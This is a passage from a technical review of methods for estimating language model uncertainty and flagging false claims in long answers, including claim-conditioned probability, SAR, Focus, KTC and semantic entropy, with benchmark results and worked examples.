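Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. A confident model may still be wrong, but each confident mistake adds a large amount to its average loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. If "confident" means giving one answer a probability of at least $\gamma$ (more than a half), and $\bar L$ is the average loss, the theorem by Tomov and colleagues comes down to

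$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confident}) \geq 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{confident})}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.95$ and a model has an average loss of 0.3 and answers 80% of questions confidently, at least 87% of those answers must be right. Neither guarantee holds when a question has several true answers, because a well-trained model should then spread its probability among them.

### Questions with several true answers

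To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of true answers. They took 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that often have more than one reading. They counted how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia, and used an entailment model to check that the passage stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the true distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna.

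They then tested whether each uncertainty score ranked questions by the size of the gap between this distribution and the model's. The measure works like AUROC. The table gives the range over six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, three base and three instruction-tuned. The ensemble combines models from three developers.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
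|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely answer text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Semantic entropy also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and it did about as badly as iterative prompting. Scores were better on AmbigQA partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. *MAQA* reports a similar contrast in ordinary error detection. AUROC fell more from single-answer to multiple-answer questions on its own dataset than on AmbigQA.

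The problem grew with model size. On the *MAQA* questions, the answer-probability score fell from 0.63 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the 27-billion version, while on trivia it rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their high entropy does reflect ignorance. Larger models know more of the valid answers. On questions with the widest spread of true answers, many scores ranked in the wrong direction, because a model with low entropy cannot match that spread.

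These results depend on an unusual definition of error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always correct, but the method gives it an epistemic gap of about 0.9 because it never mentions Anna. A model that assigns a probability of only one half to the right answer to a trivia question has a smaller gap, 0.69. The near-chance figures therefore show that the scores don't track how closely a model reproduces Wikipedia's mix of answers, but the scores could still be better at finding false answers. The choice of corpus matters much less, as two other text collections gave nearly the same results.

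Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what a reader needs. They built 539 sets of three related questions from *MAQA*. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks information needed to answer it. Across three open models, every type of uncertainty score correlated best with correctness on the single-answer questions. Answer length can't explain this, because answers to the three kinds of question had similar lengths.

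On the questions with several valid answers, mean token entropy and the entropy of sampled sequences could do better than scores based on agreement between samples. Agreement scores directly penalise a model for naming the Royalists in one sample and the Parliamentarians in another. Token scores also penalise this variety, but evidently less in some cases. On the questions with missing information, the models mostly picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so token probabilities understated the uncertainty. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked well on these questions, especially with the largest of the three models.

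### Coins and dice

For some prompts, a model should spread its probability over several valid answers. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten prompts about chance, such as flipping a coin or picking a playing card. They asked for only the result, took five samples for each prompt, and repeated the test with an instruction to choose fairly or at random. Every response was a valid outcome, but the models usually gave it a probability far higher than its true chance.

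| Prompt | Probability with even odds | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, told to be fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. GPT-4.1's entropy for the coin was 0.0002 bits, compared with a fair coin's 1 bit. DeepSeek's figures are a less reliable record of how the software chose its answers. Its recorded probability for the die roll averaged 0.3 without the fairness instruction and 0.59 with it, which would make ten fours in ten rolls extremely unlikely.

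The experiment shows that low token entropy is no evidence that a question has only one right answer. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would give the wrong odds if asked for them, because the model was asked for a single result, and "heads" is an acceptable reply. Training after pretraining is a likely cause of the low entropy. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most of their questions, including many with several true answers.

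### Testing whether a suggestion changes the answer

One distribution can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so some methods run the model again with a changed prompt. Yadkori and colleagues proposed one such method, iterative prompting, in 2024, and Tomov and colleagues tested a version based on their design. The method adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures how much the model's probabilities change. A model that has learned where Berg was born should give the same answer when the prompt mentions another town, but a model that is guessing may well switch to that town.

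The method measures this as the mutual information between the model's first answer and a second answer it gives after seeing the first. If the model picks a French city at random and ignores the answer it was shown, the two answers are independent and the score is zero. If it picks one of four birthplaces and then repeats the answer it was shown, the score is ln 4. In principle, this separates the two cases in the first table using only one model.

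Iterative prompting works only if models resist suggested answers when they know the right one and repeat them only when they don't. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, citing research in which models followed a prompt that contradicted what they had learned. A model might also repeat "Lyon" because the word is in the prompt. In their tests on questions with several answers, iterative prompting was at most slightly better than the other scores. They used only ten samples per question and judged the method by how well it tracked the gap between the model's probabilities and the answers' frequencies in Wikipedia, so the result doesn't settle how well it would detect false answers.

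Ahdritz and colleagues tried a similar idea on single tokens. They first trained a small model on artificial questions with one-bit answers. A marker at the start of each question showed whether the answer was fixed, and so could be memorised, or random each time. When the prompt already included the question with an answer, the model adopted that answer for fixed questions but still gave both answers equal probability for random ones. A language model can therefore learn to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

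With real text, they took a passage, added one of the model's own likely next tokens, and placed the result before the original passage, with a separator to mark them as different documents. They repeated this for several candidate tokens and recorded the lowest resulting entropy. If any candidate made the model certain, they counted its original uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it came from ignorance. For Meta's LLaMA models, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for ordinary entropy. Without the separator, it fell to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of open models, the method was close to guessing and no better than entropy.

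### Predicting a larger model's confidence

Ahdritz and colleagues took the labels in that test from a larger model with more knowledge, as a stand-in for the true distribution of free text, which nobody has. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the larger one is nearly certain, the answer was probably learnable, so they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both are uncertain, they treat it as roughly aleatoric.

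They applied this to Wikipedia articles created after the models' training ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorised them. They chose tokens on which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads that model's internal activations, to predict the 65-billion-parameter model's confidence. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with only 0.54 for the small model's entropy. After training on Wikipedia alone, the probe still scored 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament debates and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

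The low figure for entropy is partly a result of the design. The researchers selected tokens with similar entropy, so an entropy threshold could do little to separate them. This choice was reasonable because the two models' entropies are otherwise strongly correlated, and a probe could succeed by copying the small model's entropy. They also left out cases between "nearly certain" and "as uncertain as the small model". Including these cases lowered accuracy from over 80% to about 75%.

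Still, the probe distinguished tokens with similar entropy, so the small model's activations contain information that its next-token entropy doesn't. It is less clear whether this helps to find false claims. Facts that neither model has learned count as aleatoric, although even a large model is likely to guess at them. The larger model may also be confident and wrong. The main tests used text written by people, so they didn't cover claims that the small model made itself.

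### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", a second model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US", and the first model answers each version. With $X$ for the question and $C$ for a clarification, the entropy splits into

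$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid X, C)]}_{\text{remaining}}.$$

This has the same form as the ensemble formula, but the labels are swapped. Disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric because it comes from an ambiguous question. If ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy that remains after clarification is an estimate of the epistemic part.

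The researchers tested the aleatoric term on 200 AmbigQA questions, using GPT-3.5 for answers and GPT-4 for clarifications. Using the term to detect ambiguous questions gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.90, which means that much of the difficulty lies in identifying what is ambiguous. They also tried an ensemble that varied the worked examples in the prompt, a substitute for training several models that takes less compute. Its aleatoric estimate scored only 0.54, because it was just as high for clear questions as for ambiguous ones.

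The assumption about ambiguity is the method's main weakness for long factual answers. "Name a city in France" is clear, so its clarifications should be empty or all mean the same thing. The method would then assign the whole ln 4 to the remaining term, just as it would for four guesses at a birthplace. Hou and colleagues say that this term differs from the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the aleatoric term. Their method detects questions that need clarification, but most of the variety in a biography comes from a clear request with many good answers.

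### Do the formulas measure what they name?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the standard split but dispute the labels. They consider a yes-or-no question where the learner is unsure of the probability $\theta$ of "yes", and compare two states of belief. In the first, every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance. In the second, the learner has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, so the answer is either certainly "no" or certainly "yes".

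| Belief about $\theta$ | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally plausible | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally plausible | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second learner has ruled out almost every possibility but gets the higher epistemic score. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. This is also why it misses a gap in knowledge shared by all the models in an ensemble.

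They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcome is random. In experiments with image classifiers, the estimated aleatoric part fell in three of four cases as training data increased, although more data doesn't make the images clearer. The estimate evidently included some of the learner's ignorance.

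Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in *Position* and argue that dividing uncertainty into two kinds doesn't suit chatbots. They list several definitions of epistemic uncertainty, including disagreement between plausible models, the number of models still plausible, and distance from the training data. For the learner who has narrowed $\theta$ to 0 or 1, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the first definition, is nearly zero under the second, and depends on the data under the third. They also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they contained nearly the same information.

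A conversation also changes which uncertainty is reducible. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. A chatbot that must answer at once can't reduce its uncertainty about the country, so that uncertainty is aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic if the chatbot can reduce it by asking. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study how systems notice missing information, ask for it, and explain the doubts that remain.

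Defenders of the distinction reply that the two terms remain useful despite the conflicting definitions, because they quickly convey what a method is for and matter in training, where a developer wants to collect data on questions that more data could settle. Kirchhof and colleagues agree but ask researchers to say which definition they use and for what purpose. Mutual information can also be defended against the charge that it gives the wrong result for the learner with two hypotheses. A single observed outcome would show that learner which hypothesis is true, so a measure of how much there is to learn from the outcome should be at its maximum.

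The dispute matters less for detecting false claims than for a general theory of uncertainty. A detector only needs to distinguish conflicting answers, such as four possible birthplaces for one person, from answers that can all be true. That distinction doesn't depend on which uncertainty a system could reduce, but making it requires reading the candidate answers.

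## How can token scores be combined into a score for a claim?

Telling rival answers apart from compatible ones requires reading the candidate words at each step. Fadeeva and colleagues give that job to a small second model, as one part of a pipeline for checking long answers without outside sources:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. Software matches each claim to the words in the answer that express it.
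3. A formula combines the token scores of those words into one score.
4. A threshold, chosen on a separate set of labelled claims, decides which claims to flag.

### Matching claims to tokens

Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4 split biographies into claims. They then gave ChatGPT each claim with its original sentence and told it to list, in order, the words that help derive the claim. These words are often scattered across the sentence. The biography of Madonna credits her with Grammys, a Golden Globe and an Emmy in a single list, so the claim about the Emmy takes its verb from the start and its object from the end. For about 5% of the claims by Vicuna 13b, ChatGPT refused the task or listed words that weren't in the sentence. The researchers left these claims out of their results, but a real system would have no score for them.

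Claims can also share words. All three prize claims include "won", so uncertainty about that verb raises all three scores. Sharing also affects the display, because the system doesn't highlight a word that belongs to both a flagged claim and an unflagged one. This works well when only the number of Grammys is wrong, but a false word shared by several claims stays unmarked if even one of them isn't flagged.

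Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) object in *MUCH*, a benchmark for claim scores, that a language model needs at least as much computation to write out the claims as to write the answer, and may split the same answer differently next time. Their own program cuts the text wherever a function word or punctuation mark follows a content word. Every token then belongs to exactly one segment, and the splitting adds only 0.2% to the time it takes to generate the answers. But many segments aren't claims. For example, the program splits "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" into "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis", and nobody can check "was Clovis" by itself.

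### How much the other tokens dilute the signal

Suppose a claim has 12 tokens and only one of them, say a year, carries the fact. When the model is guessing, the surprisal of that token is 1.5 nats higher on average, which makes the token about 4.5 times less probable. The surprisal of every token also varies for harmless reasons, with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. For a sum over $n$ tokens, the chance that a guessed claim scores higher than a known one is

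$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{0.8\sqrt{2n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor of 2 is there because both claims in the comparison are noisy. With $n = 1$, the year alone gives 0.91. With $n = 12$, the sum gives only 0.65.

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding surprisals, so a product and a sum rank claims the same way. A mean also gives this ranking if all the claims have the same length. The maximum does somewhat better because a harmless token affects it only when that token has the highest score in the claim. The table also includes a second case, in which four of the 12 tokens each carry an independent 1.5 nats of signal.

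| Score for the claim | One factual token | Four factual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, product or mean | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Maximum | 0.73 | 0.93 |

The second case is less common than it seems, because the tokens of a long name are predictable after the first one or two and so add little signal. The calculation also makes the maximum look better than it is, because it assumes that all tokens have the same average surprisal when the model has learned the fact. In real text, a word with many synonyms can have the highest score in nearly every claim that contains it. Even so, Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the maximum token entropy worked noticeably better than the average.

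Reducing the noise before adding up the scores is a better remedy. Halving the noise on the 11 irrelevant tokens would raise the AUROC of the sum from 0.65 to 0.75, and removing it would restore the AUROC to 0.91.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to measure only uncertainty about the fact, excluding uncertainty about topic and wording. For each word in a claim, CCP takes the model's ten most probable candidates, including the written word. It replaces the written word with each candidate in turn, and an entailment model judges whether one version implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.

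- If the new version implies the original, the candidate counts as the same meaning in other words.
- If it contradicts the original, the candidate counts as a rival fact.
- If it is neutral, the candidate counts as a different topic, and the method ignores it.

The score of the written word $x_j$ is the share of the remaining probability that supports its meaning:

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k\,:\,\text{implies}} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\,:\,\text{implies or contradicts}} p(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}.$$

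Function words such as "in" automatically get a CCP of 1. The doubt score for a claim $C$ is one minus the product over its words:

$$U(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} \mathrm{CCP}(x_j).$$

In the invented sentence about Anna Berg, "She studied painting and graduated in 1931", the candidates for "painting" were "painting" (1/2), "art" (1/4), "sculpture" (1/8) and "in" (1/8). "In" is excluded because it would start a different claim. If "art" counts as having the same meaning as "painting", the score is 3/4 divided by 7/8, or 0.86. A strict entailment model might classify "art" as neutral, since a student of art need not study painting. "Art" would then be excluded too, and the score would be 1/2 divided by 5/8, or 0.80.

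For "1931", the candidates were "1931" and "1932" (3/8 each) and "Norway" (1/4). Excluding "Norway" leaves "1931" with half of the remaining probability, so its score is 0.5. The other words in both claims score 1, because their alternatives either mean the same thing or start another topic.

| Claim | Doubt from plain probabilities | Doubt from CCP |
|---|---|---|
| She studied painting | 0.94 | 0.14 |
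| She graduated in 1931 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Plain probabilities make both claims look almost certainly wrong and put them in the wrong order. CCP identifies the year as the doubtful part.

CCP can't detect uncertainty that is no longer in the token distribution. After "the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts in", the model gave "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.98, so its CCP is at least 0.98 even if Berg studied in Oslo. CCP can still catch some extra errors indirectly, because fewer false alarms let a user flag claims at a lower level of uncertainty.

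### Results by model and language

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people per language. The English biographies were up to 256 tokens long. They scored each biography with the probabilities of the model that wrote it, whereas HalluEntity used probabilities from other models. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, labelled the English claims using Wikipedia, and people labelled the claims in other languages. The table gives AUROC.

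| Model and language | CCP | Product of probabilities | Maximum token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13b, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6b, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Jais 13b, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
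| Vikhr 7b, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

CCP leads in every row, usually by 0.05 to 0.07 over the better of the two plain scores. The lead is small for the two OpenAI models, and the margins of error (0.02 to 0.08) are wide enough to account for it. OpenAI's interface also returned only five candidates per token, and in a separate test, cutting the number from ten to five lowered performance by about 0.02.

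CCP looks much better on hand-labelled English claims, where its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for maximum token entropy and 0.72 for FActScore, which has access to Wikipedia. This test had only 100 claims, about 30 of them false, so CCP's lead of 0.06 over FActScore could easily be chance. FActScore also returns only "supported" or "not supported", which limits its AUROC because it can't rank claims within either group.

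The choice of formula mattered little. For Vicuna, the product of the CCP values reached 0.66, the mean 0.65 and the minimum 0.64. This may be because most harmless words already score close to 1, so they add little noise to any of the three. Every method did worse as the researchers included more sentences from each biography. The researchers suggest this is because models begin with easy facts and move on to harder ones.

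Multiplying token scores over a whole answer is less useful. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares scores for complete outputs on 12 datasets. On average, CCP did worse than perplexity, which takes the mean over tokens (0.33 against 0.39, where higher is better). On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, CCP scored 0.03, the product of probabilities scored 0.00, and perplexity scored 0.40.

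### Why CCP scored 0.57 on HalluEntity

Surprisingly, CCP lost its lead over surprisal on HalluEntity, where it did no better. Its AUROC of 0.57 was not far below the results above. ChatGPT wrote the HalluEntity biographies, and CCP had reached only 0.58 on biographies by GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, even with that model's own probabilities.

The most likely cause is that Yeh and colleagues gave the entailment model the preceding context along with each candidate. Fadeeva and colleagues gave it only the words of the claim up to the candidate. When they gave it the whole sentence so far, the AUROC for Vicuna fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Two long passages that differ in one word look very similar, and the entailment model too often judged that one implied the other. If nearly every candidate counts as having the same meaning, CCP is close to 1 for nearly every word, whether the word is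 true or false.

The detailed results fit this explanation. With Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best balanced precision and recall flagged every unit in the text. This can happen when most units are tied at zero doubt, because no threshold can separate them. The units with higher scores were still false more often than average. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall, was 0.25 for CCP and 0.17 for surprisal.

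For 16 of the 17 models, the best threshold flagged everything. The exception was Phi-2, whose best threshold flagged 27% of the false units at a precision of 26%, so it also flagged about 13% of the true ones. If the scores contained no other information, these two rates would give an AUROC of 0.57, which matches the measured value.

Other differences probably contributed. Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores over each labelled unit and did not describe any special treatment of function words. In the original tests, setting the scores of function words to 1 improved AUROC by 0.03. The probabilities also came from models that hadn't written the text. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised this practice because such a model might have generated something quite different.

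### Weighting tokens by relevance

CCP changes the score of each word, whereas SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", changes how much each word counts. For Duan and colleagues, the relevance $R_i$ of a token is the change in meaning in their deletion test. The token-level version of SAR is a weighted average of surprisal:

$$\mathrm{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}\, s_i.$$

Suppose the four tokens in the answer "density of an object" have surprisals of 0.5, 6, 0.5 and 1 bits. The plain average is 2 bits, mostly because the word "of" has such a high surprisal. With relevance weights of 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, the weighted average is about 0.9 bits.

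On two sets of short questions and four chat models, this weighting averaged an AUROC of 0.678, barely above the plain sum (0.675) but further above the plain average (0.644). The full SAR method reached 0.724, but most of that gain came from comparing several sampled answers. The correctness labels were based on word overlap with a reference, which can inflate the AUROC of scores that rise with length, so the sum may look better here than it is.

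The weights helped more on HalluEntity, where SAR scored 0.67. Some of this gain probably comes from giving little weight to function words, which are rarely false. But SAR still missed about half of the false units at its best threshold, partly because the deletion test gives some names low weights.

### Keywords, rare words and inherited doubt

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Focus, the method with the best result on HalluEntity. Focus uses only the scores of keywords, such as names, nouns and numbers, and adjusts those scores in two ways.

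First, it corrects for rarity. Common words take up probability at many positions simply because they fit almost anywhere. Focus multiplies each candidate's probability by its inverse document frequency (IDF), a number that is high for words found in few documents, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat p(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathrm{idf}(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,\mathrm{idf}(u)}.$$

If "painting" and "in" each have a probability of 0.5 and their IDF values are 4 and 0.1, the corrected probability of "painting" is 0.98. The token's own score $h_i$ is its corrected surprisal plus the effective number of candidates, which is 2 raised to the corrected entropy.

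Second, Focus passes doubt on from earlier tokens, so the full score of a keyword is

$$y_i = h_i + 0.9 \sum_{j<i} w_{ij}\, y_j.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ come from the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one, and they add up to 1. This step addresses the "Copenhagen" problem. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses surprisal in place of $h_i$. "Copenhagen" has a surprisal of only 0.03 bits. If its attention is split equally between "Royal" (2 bits) and "Danish" (1 bit), it receives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 bits from them.

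The same step can make true claims look doubtful. If every token were a keyword with the same own score $h$, the total would climb towards $10h$ over the course of the text, because $y = h + 0.9y$ has the solution $y = 10h$. Function words with a score of zero limit this growth in real text, but the growth may still help explain why Yeh and colleagues found that Focus raised more false alarms towards the ends of sentences.

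Focus also needs the attention weights, which many current systems don't store. Dentan and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up models, does not make the weights available.

### Tests on shorter answers

MUCH contains 4,873 answers by four small open models in English, French, Spanish and German, with 20,751 labelled segments. Each question has a Wikipedia page that should contain the answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used parts of that page to label every segment. Dentan and colleagues kept only the answers where the two models agreed on every segment.

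| Score | AUROC | Added computing time, as a share of generation |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.77 | 124% |
| SAR, token weights only | 0.75 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.73 | 0.5% |

CCP again came first, but by a smaller margin than on the biographies. Its best-known weakness here is the running time it adds. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an overhead of only 8%, but their figure excludes the time for splitting and matching claims.

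These answers average 24.5 tokens, much shorter than a biography, because the models were prompted to reply very concisely. The filter lowered the average length further because it tended to remove longer answers, which give two judges more chances to disagree. The removed answers had about 8.5 segments each, twice as many as those kept. MUCH therefore tests scores for parts of short answers, not long ones.

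In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) replaced the entailment model with word statistics. They reasoned that rival facts can fill the same place in a sentence. For example, the tokens "699" and "499" can both follow "$1,", and they have similar neighbours in ordinary text. For each token, the researchers collected the few tokens that most often appear next to it in Wikipedia. The more of these neighbours two candidate tokens share, the more the method treats them as rivals.

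Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) uses these comparisons to link the 24 most probable candidates in a graph, with stronger links between candidates that don't contradict each other. It then applies a formula for how heat spreads through a network to produce a matrix in which well-connected candidates are nearly interchangeable. It scales this matrix by the candidates' probabilities. The score is the scaled matrix's von Neumann entropy, which is ordinary entropy applied to the matrix's eigenvalues.

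Suppose two of the 24 candidates have a probability of 1/2 each and the others have almost none. Ordinary entropy is 1 bit. If all the candidates are completely incompatible, KTC also gives 1 bit. If they are all compatible, KTC gives about 0.07 bits with one of the paper's recommended settings.

The neighbour test is crude. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, pairs of months scored 0.24 on average and synonyms 0.86, as intended. But pairs of animals scored 0.83, so the method would treat the choice between two animals as barely contradictory.

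On 698 hand-labelled answers, KTC had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for CCP and 0.67 for token entropy. At the strictest thresholds, where each method finds up to 20% of the false segments, KTC's average precision was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for CCP and 0.70 for entropy. KTC added under 6% to the generation time and needed no graphics processor.

KTC's advantage over CCP disappeared on 4,673 answers with machine-made labels, where both had an average precision of 0.94. Dentan and colleagues point out that a few wrong labels can distort precision at strict thresholds. But they also chose KTC's settings on the hand-labelled answers, which may partly explain its lead there, even though they tried several settings for CCP too.

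### Learned combinations

A classifier can learn from labelled examples which features to combine. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) computes the average, extremes and spread of token log-probabilities, along with the entropy and its jumps from token to token. It averages these features over several sampled answers to each question and feeds them into a logistic regression.

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on biographies written by Mistral 7B, with labels from GPT-4o. For each token, the network takes the log-probabilities of the top candidates and the attention to a few preceding tokens. They again measured the area under the precision-recall curve. On the biographies, guessing scores 0.29, mean token entropy 0.42, CCP 0.50 and the trained network 0.66. The network also beat CCP on all seven topics outside its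 training data, for example by 0.47 to 0.27 on films and 0.37 to 0.17 on historical events.

Attention is an internal signal of the model, so these gains don't show that token scores alone contain much more information. The same caution applies to Itkin's detector for answers based on source documents, because only six of its 33 features come from a language model's probabilities. Another 20 describe the text itself, and seven measure whether the source supports it.

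### How much of the gap closes

Among methods that don't need training on labelled claims, CCP has the most consistent lead. It improved AUROC over the better plain score by 0.01 to 0.09 in its authors' tests and by about 0.02 to 0.04 in the two later tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of token entropy was 0.20 lower on LongFact than on filtered trivia questions, so a gain of 0.04 from CCP on LongFact would close a fifth of that gap. The same gain could close most or all of the much smaller gap between LongFact and unfiltered trivia.

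Under the normal-noise model from the dilution example, Vicuna's improvement from 0.60 to 0.66 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.6 times as high. Reaching the 0.91 of an undiluted factual token would take more than five times the original ratio. Confident false claims limit what any filter can achieve, because removing noise doesn't help when the factual token has no extra surprisal.

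On MUCH, CCP found 48% of the false segments at a 10% false positive rate. At those rates, CCP would correctly flag about 9 of the 18 false entities in the earlier example of a long answer, missing the other half, and wrongly flag about 10 of the 102 true ones. Token entropy would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 10. The 48% comes from answers of about 25 tokens.

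## Does measuring disagreement between meanings solve the problem?

CCP discounts alternative wordings one token at a time, while semantic entropy does this for whole answers. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and a *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues a year later made it a common point of comparison for new detectors. It works well when an answer makes one claim, but researchers have to adapt it for long answers, and the results depend on how they do so.

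### From samples to a score

1. The model answers the question several times, often ten, with random sampling.
2. An entailment model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $C_i$ and rescales the sums so that they total 1.
4. The score is the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x).$$

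The entailment model reads each answer together with the question. "Paris" alone implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris". Two answers that mean the same as a third should also mean the same as each other, so a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each group.

Suppose the samples are "Paris" with probability 0.3, "It's Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. Adding the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing gives 0.5 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.83 and 0.17, so the semantic entropy is 0.45 nats.

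A simpler version ignores the probabilities and counts answers. If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the score is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score 2.30. The count-based version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose developers don't release probabilities. In the *Nature* study, it did about as well as the full version. It tends to miss rare meanings, since a meaning with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

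### Results for single questions

In the first tests, by Kuhn and colleagues, ten sampled answers to a trivia question contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings reached 0.79. But the correctness labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, which can favour some uncertainty scores over others.

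Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The table gives the average over the 30 pairs of model and question set.

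| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Naive entropy uses length-normalised sequence probabilities and does not group the answers, so the difference of 0.10 measures fairly directly what grouping adds when the model replies in full sentences. The result was also stable, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

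Grouping answers by meaning removes less variation when the scored text is a bare name, because a name has few alternative wordings. On the filtered trivia questions that Obeso and colleagues used, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for the smaller Llama model and 0.81 for the larger one, slightly below token entropy at 0.94 and 0.84. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how the model's probability is spread.

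A semantic entropy threshold for flagging answers also carries over fairly well from one kind of question to another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds for 19 methods on school mathematics problems and applied them to trivia questions. With Llama-3-8B, the recall of semantic entropy missed its target by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for the full SAR method and 26 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

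### When do two answers mean the same?

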